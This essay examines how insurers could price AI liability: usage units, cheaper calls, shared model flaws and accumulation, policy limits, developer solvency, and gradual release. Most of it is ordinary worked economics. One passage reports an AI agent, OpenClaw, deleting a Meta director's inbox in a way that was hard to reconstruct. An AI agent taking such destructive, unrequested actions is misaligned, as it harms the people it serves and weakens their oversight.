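Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to measure use directly. They call revenue and company size crude, since a company that occasionally uses a model to summarize documents has a very different risk from one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. They would rather count API calls or tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their formula is:

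premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry that uses it. Accumulation adds a margin in case many customers suffer losses at once.

Suppose incidents cost $5,000 on average and happen once in a million calls, and a company makes 10 million calls a year. The expected loss is $50,000. If good safeguards multiply this by 0.8, a risky industry by 1.5 and accumulation by 1.2, the result is $72,000. With a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $80,000. At 20 million calls it would be $160,000. But if the insurer uses revenue instead of calls, the premium depends on how much the company earns, regardless of how often it uses the model.

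### Comparing the units

Trout and colleagues found problems with each unit when they tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They rejected AI companies' total revenue as a measure of use because it mixes consumers with businesses, free versions distort it, and subscription fees are a poor indicator of how heavily people use a model. Counting users includes people on free versions, but it counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who runs agents all day.

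Developers also use their own models, which brings in no revenue and no customers. An insurer that based its premiums on revenue, users or customers' calls would have collected nothing for the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Bouska notes that an exposure base can be zero even when the risk is significant. To avoid this, the insurer could count every call to a model, including those from the developer's own staff.

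API calls are a flawed measure of risk because a call can be anything from a spelling check to a day of autonomous work. Suppose two companies make a million calls each. One checks spelling and has expected losses of $1,000, while the other pays invoices and has expected losses of $99,000. An insurer that charges both 5 cents a call collects $50,000 from each, which covers the combined expected losses. If a rival then wins over the spelling company with a $2,000 policy, the first insurer is left with a customer that pays $50,000 and has expected losses of $99,000. Bouska calls this skimming the cream, and it can happen whenever a competitor notices a difference in risk that an insurer's rates don't reflect.

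The insurer could avoid the loss by charging different rates for different calls, but it would need to know what each agent has permission to do. Insurance Journal's *If AI Compute Is an Investable Asset, AI Agency Must Become Insurable* (2026) compares an agent that recommends purchases with one that makes them. The companies using these agents may pass the same check of their internal controls, but the second agent can lose far more money.

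Tokens reflect the size of a job better than calls do, since a day of work usually takes more text than a spelling check. But Trout and colleagues warn that lengthy reasoning can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a slightly better answer. Providers also count tokens differently, and Google's count is especially high because it includes AI in ordinary searches. Token counts also don't track the size of a possible loss, since an agent can send a million dollars to the wrong account using very few tokens.

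*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring risk per episode, which is one task for one customer together with the record of the agent's steps. This is closer to what causes the harm, but tasks are getting bigger. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. If the jobs customers gave agents grew at the same rate, a fixed charge per task would cover much more work than before. Agent-hours have a similar problem, because a faster agent can do more in an hour.

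| Unit | What it tracks | What it misses | Who can verify it | How a company could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Paid business | Free use, internal use, open weights, price changes | Accountants and tax authorities | Book sales through another company |
| Users | How many people use the model | How much each person uses it | The developer, except for shared or duplicate accounts | Let several people share an account |
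| API calls | Requests from other software | The size of each request, and use through the developer's own app | The developer, from billing records | Combine several jobs into one call |
| Tokens | How much text the model processes | What the model does with it | The developer, by its own method of counting | Split text into fewer, longer tokens |
| Completed tasks | Jobs the model finishes | How long or dangerous each job is, and failed attempts | The developer or its customer, if they agree on what a task is | Record several jobs as one |
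| Agent-hours | How long agents run | How much they do in that time | Whoever keeps the agents' logs | Use faster agents |

The insurer might use the seller's own billing unit, in line with Dorweiler's preference for existing measures, but AI companies keep changing theirs. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, Salesforce launched its customer-service agents at $2 per conversation, met resistance from customers and now offers three pricing plans. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, moved from a flat fee per person to pricing based partly on usage. An insurer that had started charging per conversation when Salesforce did would already have claims records that were hard to compare with its new policies.

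If a policyholder uses another company's model, its insurer can check the usage figures with the developer. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get this information directly from developers, including how often agents take consequential actions such as running code or moving money. Counting those actions might track the risk better than counting everything an agent does. If the policyholder is the developer, though, it would be reporting the usage figures that determine its own premium. The insurer would need an outside auditor to check them, whereas revenue already appears in accounts and tax returns.

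Policyholders and insurers may also prefer not to share more data. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, policyholders worry that an insurer will use it against them in a dispute over a claim. An insurer that discovers a weakness and does nothing about it could be sued. Bouska also describes underwriters who deliberately underestimate a customer's exposure to offer a cheaper policy than their competitors. An audit is supposed to correct the estimate, but it usually comes eighteen months later.

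### When a call gets cheaper

Suppose a developer charges 1 cent a call and sells a billion calls a year, for revenue of $10 million. Expected claims are $200,000, so its insurer charges $20 per $1,000 of revenue. The developer then cuts its price to half a cent and sells 2 billion calls. Its revenue is still $10 million and its premium is still $200,000, but if each call is as risky as before, expected claims have doubled to $400,000.

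The premium can even fall as use grows. If the lower price had attracted only half a billion more calls, an increase of 50 percent, revenue would have dropped to $7.5 million and the premium would have dropped by 25 percent, to $150,000.

Revenue became a popular exposure base partly because it rises with inflation. Biondi and Thompson worked at the Insurance Services Office, which sets standard rates for American insurers, during the high inflation around 1980. Inflation made claims more expensive, but it also raised customers' sales, so the premium grew without the insurer having to ask regulators for a higher rate. Even so, general liability losses rose 413 percent from 1970 to 1979, while sales of durable goods rose only 151 percent. When a product's price falls, the insurer collects less premium for each unit sold, even if the risk stays the same.

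In the worked example, competition pushes the price down to the developer's costs. A strictly liable developer spends $1 million on care and $2 million on premiums per billion calls, so the price is $3 million per billion. At that price it sells 8 billion calls, earns $24 million in revenue and pays its insurer $16 million. The insurer would collect the same amount by charging two thirds of revenue instead of $2 million per billion calls. Now suppose better software halves the cost of care to $0.5 million per billion calls, and the insurer keeps its old rate.

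| Premium after care gets cheaper | Price per billion calls | Calls (billions) | Total premium | Expected harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million per billion calls | 2.5 | 8.5 | 17 | 17 | 36.1 |
| Two thirds of revenue | 1.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 | 35.6 |

Money is in millions of dollars.

The revenue-based premium is now only $1 million per billion calls. The developer handles a billion calls too many, and the insurer collects half of what it expects to pay out. The insurer could raise its rate to 80 percent of revenue the following year, which would bring the developer back to 8.5 billion calls. But if costs kept falling, the new rate would soon be too low as well.

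A steeper fall in price would leave a bigger gap. Suppose a given ability became 13 times cheaper in a year. If customers kept buying the same ability and each use carried the same risk, an insurer that set its rate from last year's prices would collect about 8 percent of what it needed.

In practice the shortfall should be smaller, because customers don't keep buying the same level of capability. Trout and colleagues point out that businesses use cheap models for routine work and the most advanced ones for complex work, and that the advanced models' price per token hasn't fallen as fast. A new model may also do more or less harm per call than the old one, so the insurer has to reconsider the rate whichever unit it uses.

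Published figures show how fast spending and use have grown, but not how the price of a typical call has changed. Trout and colleagues found that businesses' annual spending on API access to the most advanced models grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025. If the average price of a call halved over those two years, the number of calls would have grown 50-fold. Daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. Many of those messages come from people who pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, so comparing them with businesses' spending wouldn't give a price per message.

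Revenue can mismeasure risk even when prices aren't falling. Biondi and Thompson compare a manufacturer of expensive, safe chain saws with one that sells cheap saws with few safety features. If both sell the same number, the first has higher sales and pays a higher premium, although it should expect fewer accidents. An AI developer that charged more because it spent more on safeguards would be overcharged in the same way. Biondi and Thompson also note that a manufacturer with its own shops records retail prices, while one that sells to retailers records lower wholesale prices for the same goods. Two AI developers could likewise report different revenue for the same number of calls if one sold its model directly and the other sold it through a cloud company.

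Insurers have dealt with this kind of unfairness before without giving up a premium base that is easy to check. Workers' compensation premiums depend on payroll, so in the 1980s a construction company with high wages paid more than a low-wage competitor with the same expected injuries. Some employers and unions wanted insurers to use hours worked instead. Insurers mostly kept payroll, but California split six types of construction work into high-wage and low-wage groups with separate rates.

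An AI insurer could similarly keep charging by revenue but set a higher rate when calls are cheap. In the first example, a rate of $40 per $1,000 would produce the required $400,000 premium after the price fell to half a cent. But the insurer would have to count the calls to know the price per call, and it could then charge by the call instead.

Insurers can change to a new base, but it takes time. In 1986 and 1987 the Insurance Services Office moved many shops from floor area to gross sales. Shops with unusually high sales for their size would have faced a sudden increase in premiums, so the Office limited the changes and phased them in over five years. Bouska wasn't sure the new base was better, because a shop selling expensive imported shoes might have the same sales as a discount store but far fewer customers who could get hurt.

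### Counting products in use

Ideally, an insurer covering dangerous products would count how many are in use. Biondi and Thompson imagine two makers of printing presses with equal sales this year, one of which has been in business much longer. The older company's earlier presses are still running and can still injure people, so it should expect more claims. Bouska agreed that counting products in use during the year would be more precise than counting sales, but thought the number was too hard to get. McClenahan wrote that it "would generally be impossible to determine".

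When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every call, including those by free users and its own employees, along with the time and the model version. These records could help an insurer charge for release speed as well as scale. If a model is most dangerous when it's new, the insurer could charge $3 million per billion calls in the first month and $1 million per billion after that. It couldn't do this with a single revenue figure for the year. Once the developer switches off an old version, nobody can use it any more, which largely avoids the problem of old printing presses staying in use. Harm from work the old version has already done can still turn up later.

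Use is hard to measure when a model's weights are open. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the model from an official site, but one person may never run it while another copies it to a thousand computers. A company that hosts the model for others can count the calls to its own servers, but nobody can count the use on private machines. The developer also can't withdraw old versions, which may stay in use for years after it has stopped earning anything from them.

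Publicly available numbers can reveal little about how AI agents are used. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, reports that more than 260,000 people had marked the open-source agent now called OpenClaw as a favorite on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, within about two months of its sudden rise. OpenClaw runs on users' own computers, where it can read email and run commands. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, grew to over 2.8 million registered agents in the same period. Neither number measures how many tasks the agents carried out. In one case OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and Li notes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

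The developer of a hosted model can count the requests an agent like this sends, but if the agent uses an open-weight model on the same computer, there may be no outside record of them. Suppose people make 5 billion calls a year to a free open-weight model, with the same $2 million of residual harm per billion calls as in the worked example. Its developer has no revenue from the model and no call records, so a premium based on either would be zero, even though the expected harm is $10 million a year.

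The insurer could instead charge a fixed amount when the developer publishes the weights, based on a forecast of how many people will use them. Like any flat premium, this might persuade the developer not to publish, but it wouldn't reduce use afterwards. The charge would also have to cover many years of use. If use caused $10 million of harm a year for five years, the charge would be $50 million, ignoring interest, for a product the developer gave away.

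### Self-driving cars and the mile

The obvious unit of activity for a self-driving car is the mile. A trip counts for the same number of miles whatever the software costs and whether or not the passenger pays, and test drives without passengers count too. The car records the distance, and the company can't reduce it by relabeling the trip. Insurers already use mileage. Bouska lists it among the exposure bases for large trucking companies, and airlines' liability premiums depend on how many miles they fly paying passengers.

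Insurers can also use miles to compare the software with human drivers. If a self-driving fleet has 10 injury claims in 20 million miles and human drivers in the same city have 10 in 5 million, the fleet has a quarter as many claims per mile. These numbers are invented, but the calculation requires only records of claims and distance. The insurer still has to compare similar miles, since a quiet highway is less dangerous than a city center, but it can use separate rates for different roads. It's much harder to find a human equivalent of a million calls to a chatbot.

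A good unit doesn't guarantee enough data. Valgo, a start-up that sells simulated loss estimates to insurers, says car insurance draws on more than 30 billion claims records, while autonomous trucks and robots have almost none. Valgo benefits from emphasizing the gap, but any new fleet starts with few miles driven, and serious accidents are rare.

Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury per million miles. A self-driving fleet that was just as dangerous would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through its first million miles without one, so a clean record at that point is weak evidence that the fleet is safer. After 3 million miles, the chance would be 5 percent. But a software update can change overnight how every car in the fleet drives, and the insurer then has to decide how many of the old miles still count.

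## Whether harm and premiums grow in step with use

An insurer that sets premiums by miles driven or calls to a model treats each mile or call as a separate chance of an accident. This works for many of the ordinary mistakes AI systems make, but not for a flaw that every copy of a model shares. For example, a bad software update could make every car in a self-driving fleet dangerous at once.

### Separate accidents and shared flaws

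Suppose people use a model n times, and each use has an independent probability p of causing damage d. The expected loss is npd. The actual loss will usually be a little higher or lower, and the standard deviation measures how far it typically strays. As a fraction of the expected loss, it is

√((1 − p)/(np))

The expected number of accidents is np. The actual number typically differs from it by about 10 percent when np is 100 and by about 1 percent when np is 10,000, so an insurer with more business can predict its claims better.

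Now suppose the danger comes from a single flaw instead. It has a probability q of striking, and if it does, it harms a fraction f of all uses. The expected loss is qfnd, which also grows in proportion to use. But the actual loss is either zero or fnd, and the standard deviation as a fraction of the expected loss is

√((1 − q)/q)

The ratio of the standard deviation to the expected loss doesn't depend on the number of users, n. If q is 1 percent, the standard deviation is about ten times the expected loss.

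The table compares two models that each have an expected loss of 1 cent per user per year. The first harms one in a million users each year, at $10,000 per person harmed, and the accidents are unrelated. The second has a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that costs an average of $1 per user. The last two columns show the money an insurer would need, beyond expected claims, to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years.

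| Users | Expected loss | Extra money for separate accidents | Extra money for a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100,000 | $90,000 | $9.9 million |
| 100 million | $1 million | $270,000 | $99 million |
| 1 billion | $10 million | $820,000 | $990 million |

With a hundred times as many users, the insurer needs about nine times as much extra money to cover separate accidents, but a hundred times as much to cover a shared flaw.

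Most AI models probably carry both the risk of separate accidents and the risk of events that affect all their users together. A chatbot that occasionally gets a medicine dose wrong causes separate accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the second kind, such as an update that would make a model invent facts in answer to certain questions, or a security hole in the system that runs it.

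### What the extra capital costs

Insurers get this extra money, their capital, from investors who want a return for putting it at risk. Suppose the investors want 5 percent a year more than a safe investment would pay. With the shared flaw, each new user requires almost another dollar of capital, which adds almost 5 cents to the premium. The insurer also has to cover the 1 cent of expected claims, so it has to charge nearly 6 cents per user. With separate accidents and a billion users, the capital adds less than a hundredth of a cent to each user's premium.

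The cost of capital can therefore act as a charge for scale, but this charge can be much larger than the expected harm, and may be too large. Suppose the $2 million of residual harm per billion calls in the worked example comes from a 1 percent chance of a $200 million loss. If the insurer needed enough capital to cover the whole loss, it would have to charge about $11.9 million per billion calls. Even the first calls are worth only $11 million per billion, so a strictly liable developer that had to insure itself fully wouldn't launch the model. Without the cost of capital, it would handle 8 billion calls. Leung and colleagues expect the same problem in the real market, because a premium that covered the worst shared loss would be more than any customer would pay.

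An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, since a hurricane and an AI flaw are unlikely to strike in the same year. If it needed only a fifth as much capital for the AI policy, the premium would be about $4 million per billion calls, and the developer would stop at 6 billion calls. But the saving shrinks as the AI policy grows. A policy worth a few million dollars requires almost no capital beyond what a large insurer already holds, while one that could cost more than a hurricane needs capital of its own. So the premium per call could rise as use grows, even if the expected harm per call stayed the same.

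The rarest disasters might not add to the premium in this way. If an insurer holds capital only for losses with at least a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year, it holds none for a flaw with a 1 in 250 chance. It could cover a billion users without raising any capital for that flaw, but it would go bankrupt if the flaw struck.

Investors sometimes take on disaster risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified event happens. For a hurricane, the event can be a measured wind speed. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI, because a measure such as the length of an outage may have little to do with how much insurers owe. Governments can also pay for losses that exceed private cover, as they do for nuclear accidents, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether the public should take on risks from private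 technology that has no clear public benefit.

### One flaw, many policies

The businesses that use a model buy their own insurance, so one flaw in the model can also lead to claims on thousands of policies. Insurers call this accumulation, and prepare for it by imagining an event and adding up what they would owe.

Suppose an insurer charges 2,000 businesses $20,000 a year each for coverage. If 800 of them use the same model and a flaw costs each one $500,000, the insurer owes $400 million, or ten years of premiums. If another 400 use software from other companies that secretly runs on the same model, the insurer owes $600 million in total. These figures are invented, but they show why an insurer would want to know which model each product runs on.

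Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss from one customer but would struggle to price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake. In November 2026, Aon also warned that failures at major technology providers could cause losses across the insurance industry (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

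An insurer can try to spread its customers across different models. If the 800 businesses were split evenly between two unrelated models, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a flaw, the expected loss would be the same, but the insurer would owe $200 million in most bad years instead of $400 million. Both models would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years.

Different suppliers can have related flaws, though. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which is about the AI that insurers use themselves, points out that buying from several vendors doesn't help if they all build on the same model. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports on research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that losses can spread together even where providers differ.

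Accumulation gives insurers a reason to charge more for popular models. An insurer that already covers 800 users of one model needs more capital for the next user of that model than for a similar business using an unrelated model. It could offer the second business a discount, which would make the popular model slightly more expensive to use. Trout and colleagues include accumulation in their premium formula, but they judge the risk to be low for now, or manageable through exclusions, so the price difference would probably be small. They expect this to change quickly.

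### Where a policy limit stops the charge

Take the shared flaw again, with a 1 percent chance of costing an average of $1 per user, and suppose the developer's policy has a limit of $300 million. With n users, the expected claims are

1% × the smaller of ($1 × n) and $300 million

Expected claims rise by one cent per user up to 300 million users and then stay at $3 million. The insurer also needs no additional capital beyond that point, because it can't lose more than the limit. At one billion users the expected harm is $10 million, so the insurer's expected payments cover only 30% of it.

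The developer pays the rest until it runs out of assets, and the victims bear any remaining loss. The table shows what would happen if a developer with $200 million in assets were strictly liable for harm from the flaw.

| Users | Total damage | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 million | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |

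Money is in millions of dollars.

Between 300 million and 500 million users, the insurer charges nothing for additional users, but each one still adds a cent to what the developer can expect to pay itself. The coverage limit alone therefore doesn't remove the developer's reason to hold back. Beyond 500 million users, each new user still adds a cent of expected harm, but neither the insurer nor the developer pays for it. A developer with $50 billion in assets would never reach that point, because it could pay $1 for every person on Earth.

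Losses from one shared flaw may reach a coverage limit sooner than losses from separate accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that policies usually have a limit for each claim, well below the limit for the whole policy, and that everything caused by one error can count as a single claim. If a company has a $5 million limit per claim, and a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, its insurer pays at most $5 million in total. A chatbot that made 50 unrelated mistakes could produce 50 claims, each with its own $5 million limit, up to the limit for the whole policy.

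### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable one carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the cautious release, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care, which would save the company. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument to win support for better testing and safeguards.

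The argument is strongest if the cautious release has better safeguards. If the only difference is that it has a fifth as many users, negligence law supports the argument only if a court would find the wider release careless.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, safety work changes the chance of a disaster instead of its size. The disaster would do $200 billion of damage, and the developer has $5 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the developer weighs the cost of each safety program against its own chance of losing the $5 billion.

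| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Costs are in millions of dollars.

The developer chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to do more, but in his example this may not be enough. If a court accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic program. But if the court required the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to keep the basic program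 and risk bankruptcy.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, along with larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that no insurer could cover. Suppose the law made Ramakrishnan's developer carry $20 billion of cover, and its insurer set the premium according to the safety program. Together, the developer and insurer would have $25 billion to lose. The basic program would cost the developer $260 million in total, the comprehensive one $225 million and the advanced one $175 million, so it would choose the advanced program. With $38 billion to lose, it would choose the comprehensive one. Insurance can therefore correct the choice of safety program even if it covers less than a fifth of the damage.

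Compulsory cover does much less to limit the size of a release, because once the damage exceeds a developer's assets and insurance combined, the developer has no financial reason to keep it from growing. Unless those came to more than $1 trillion, the developer would lose the same amount from $1 trillion of damage as from $5 trillion. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company at about $20 billion. He reports that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover losses of every kind. A developer with only part of the damage covered still has a reason to make a disaster less likely.

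Punitive damages for near misses could give a developer a reason to be cautious. Suppose near misses are 20 times as likely as the disaster. To charge for the full risk, a court would add $50 billion to the damages for a near miss after the cautious release, and $250 billion after the wider, more profitable one. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay either amount, so the difference would give it a reason to choose the cautious release. But the court would have to judge how much worse the wider release would have made a disaster that never happened.

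### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout tested which AI developers could pay for a $20 billion disaster, a size that insurers could feasibly cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, though he thought Elon Musk's xAI was in a stronger position because of Musk's wealth. He was uncertain about OpenAI and Anthropic, since most of what they owned was software and expertise that would be hard to sell, and they might have to raise money from investors just after a disaster.

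The start-ups' finances can change quickly. Trout notes that OpenAI's revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, though one report estimated that it lost $5 billion in 2024. He expects the start-ups to end up either easily able to pay or far from able to, and warns that a major AI disaster could itself turn the AI boom into a bust.

A company that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay for the worst disasters. Alphabet, for example, could pay $20 billion several times over but could not pay $5 trillion.

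Trout doubts that developers' inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because other pressures, such as the race for customers, are stronger. He may be right about a fixed reserve, which would cost the same however many users a company had. But a premium that rises with each user would make each additional user worth less to the company, so Altman and Musk could react differently to it.

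### Whether harm grows faster than use

In the examples so far, twice as many users meant twice as much expected harm. Expected harm would grow faster if wide use made failures more likely. Trout and colleagues expect correlated failures to become more likely as businesses depend on a few models, AI agents deal with one another, and AI takes on more important work. A popular model may also attract more attackers. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw causing harm rose from 1 percent to 2 percent as a model went from 500 million to a billion users. If the flaw caused $1 of harm per user, the expected harm would rise from $5 million to $20 million.

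Wide use could also make a model safer, because more users may find a flaw sooner and the developer can fix it for all of them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that when a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version can benefit. If doubling the users to a billion cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected harm would stay at $5 million.

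The risk per use can also change for reasons unrelated to scale. Weil and colleagues expect accidents caused by a model's lack of ability to become rarer as AI improves, but think harm from AI systems with the wrong goals may increase. If a developer releases a more capable model and gains users at the same time, it's hard to tell which change affected the number of accidents.

To measure the effect of scale, researchers would need to compare incidents with use for the same model over the same period. If use grew sixfold and incidents only doubled, incidents would have grown as use to the power of about 0.4, close to what Ferreira and Minikel found for cars. But the number of recorded incidents could also change because people became more or less likely to report them.

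Insurance claims are a poor substitute for these counts. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a "relatively calm" picture, with few confirmed losses, but warns that AI's role is often impossible to prove. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), Allianz's business-insurance arm is tracking cases that could cost the whole industry about $100 million, and AI wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses. Some of those cases concern accidents blamed on AI safety systems in vehicles. Others are shareholder lawsuits accusing executives of misleading statements about AI, which can arise even if hardly anyone uses the product.

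Allianz expects claims to rise because losses usually lag behind adoption, and because even a small error rate can cause many incidents when AI is widely used. The second reason implies only that harm grows in step with use. If one call in a million goes wrong, a billion calls will cause a thousand errors, and two billion will cause two thousand. The lag could make harm seem to grow more slowly than use at first and then faster, even if the risk per call never changed.

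Outages are easier to count. Leung and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish records of them, which give insurers some idea of how often a whole service fails. But customers mostly lose time and business in an outage, while a flaw may hurt third parties when the service is running normally, so even a complete record of outages could be of little help in estimating third-party harm.

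The lack of a major shared AI loss so far isn't strong evidence that the risk is small. Suppose no such loss has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. The chance of four years without one would be 96 percent if the annual risk were 1 percent, and 66 percent if it were 10 percent. An insurer can't tell much from this record about which risk is right, but if a loss cost $1 for each of a billion users, expected claims would be $10 million a year at the lower risk and $100 million at the higher.

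## Whether slower release reduces harm

A developer can slow a release by launching later, or by launching on schedule but giving people access gradually. A later launch generally reduces harm only if somebody uses the extra time. The developer might test more, as the families suing over GPT-4o say OpenAI should have done, or other companies might repair software that the model could attack. If a flaw shows up only when customers use the model, three idle months just postpone the harm. A later launch can also reduce harm by shortening the time a model is in use, if its replacement arrives on a fixed date, but customers then lose those months of benefit too.

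Releasing an AI system gradually limits how many people encounter a flaw before anyone knows about it. How much this helps depends on how people find flaws.

### How long a flaw stays hidden

Suppose a flaw harms users at a constant rate until somebody finds it, which takes three months however many people use the model. With 1 million users, the exposure is 3 million user-months (one user-month is one person using the model for a month). If the model starts with 1 million users and the number doubles every month, the exposure in millions is

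(2³ − 1)/ln 2 ≈ 10

If 100 million people get the model on the first day and use it for three months, that is 300 million user-months. At 10 cents of harm per user-month, the flaw costs $30 million. With the same launch date but only 3 million user-months of use, it costs $300,000, and with about 10 million, it costs about $1 million.

Now suppose that the flaw can be found only through use, and finding it takes 10 million user-months. A million users need ten months to find it, and 100 million users need three days. Exposure before discovery is the same in both cases, so a slower release reduces harm only while the developer works on a fix. The table assumes that the fix takes half a month and that people keep using the model until then.

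| Release | Time to discovery | Exposure before discovery | Exposure during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million users throughout | 10 months | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 million users, doubling monthly | 3 months | 10 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| 100 million users at once | 3 days | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Exposure is in millions of user-months.

If the developer switched the model off as soon as it learned of the flaw, all three releases would do the same harm. The fastest one would also reveal the flaw almost ten months before the slowest.

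Often, researchers and users are both looking. Let a be the rate per month at which researchers find the flaw on their own, and b the rate at which each million user-months of use reveals it. With n million users, the expected exposure before discovery is

n/(a + bn)

If researchers alone would take three months on average, and use alone would take 10 million user-months, a is 1/3 and b is 1/10. A million users then have an expected exposure of 2.3 million user-months, and 100 million users have 9.7 million, only about four times as much.

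### Which failures take time and which take use

Some harms take time to appear, no matter how many people are exposed. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after it became clear that students were learning less. Trying them in every school at once wouldn't bring the exam results any sooner. An accounting program that an AI agent writes this year may also not go wrong for a few years. In these cases, starting with a small group prevents a lot of harm.

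A trial with a few thousand people will probably miss a rare mistake, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of medicine in one conversation out of 10 million. A public launch could produce the first case within days, though somebody still has to notice and report it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, write the chance that a trial with m users reveals a model's risks as

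(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain and α is less than 1. If κ is 10 million and α is 0.5, a trial with 100,000 people has a 10 percent chance of being informative. If α is close to zero, even a tiny trial is enough. The formula treats users as interchangeable, but a trial with security engineers says little about how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

The developer may already know the danger of deliberate misuse. In that case, a slower release helps if potential victims use the time to protect themselves. The number of users is a less useful measure of this risk, because one skilled attacker with access could do more damage than a million ordinary customers.

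Delay can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of pacing AI, distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress, a distinction it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, if criminals can already break into old software, delaying the release of a tool that finds the software's flaws would prolong that danger, even while reducing the chance that the tool itself is misused.

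### Economic models of gradual adoption

Economists disagree about how fast people should adopt a risky technology largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn from the passage of time alone. In their main example, a new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then can't go back to the old one.

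As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. After t years, the probability that the technology is dangerous is

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk of one has fallen from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt the technology first, while the others wait. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging, and because future benefits grow so quickly that a short wait gives up little.

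Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so these figures aren't a forecast. The 20 percent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that learning doesn't depend on use, although they also argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use. Suppose an AI system brings $1 billion of benefits a year if everyone uses it, with a 30 percent chance that it also does $4 billion of damage a year. The expected loss in the first year is $200 million. By the end of that year, people know whether the system is harmful, and they stop using it if it is. If it isn't, which has a 70 percent chance, they gain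 another $1 billion in the second year. Ignoring interest, the two years are worth $500 million on average, so launching to everyone is better than not launching.

The result changes if nobody can stop using the system. Full use for two years then loses $400 million on average, and it's better not to launch. If the risk is 20 percent instead of 30, the best plan is to start with two thirds of users. This assumes, as Gans does, that the chance of discovering in the first year that a system is harmful equals the share of people using it.

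| First-year release, 20 percent risk, no way back | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 million |
| Two thirds of users | $467 million |
| Everyone | $400 million |

Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible. Releasing a model that runs on its developer's servers is closer to reversible, because the developer can switch it off. A hosted model can still do lasting damage if someone uses it to steal data or if companies dismiss staff and use it to do their work.

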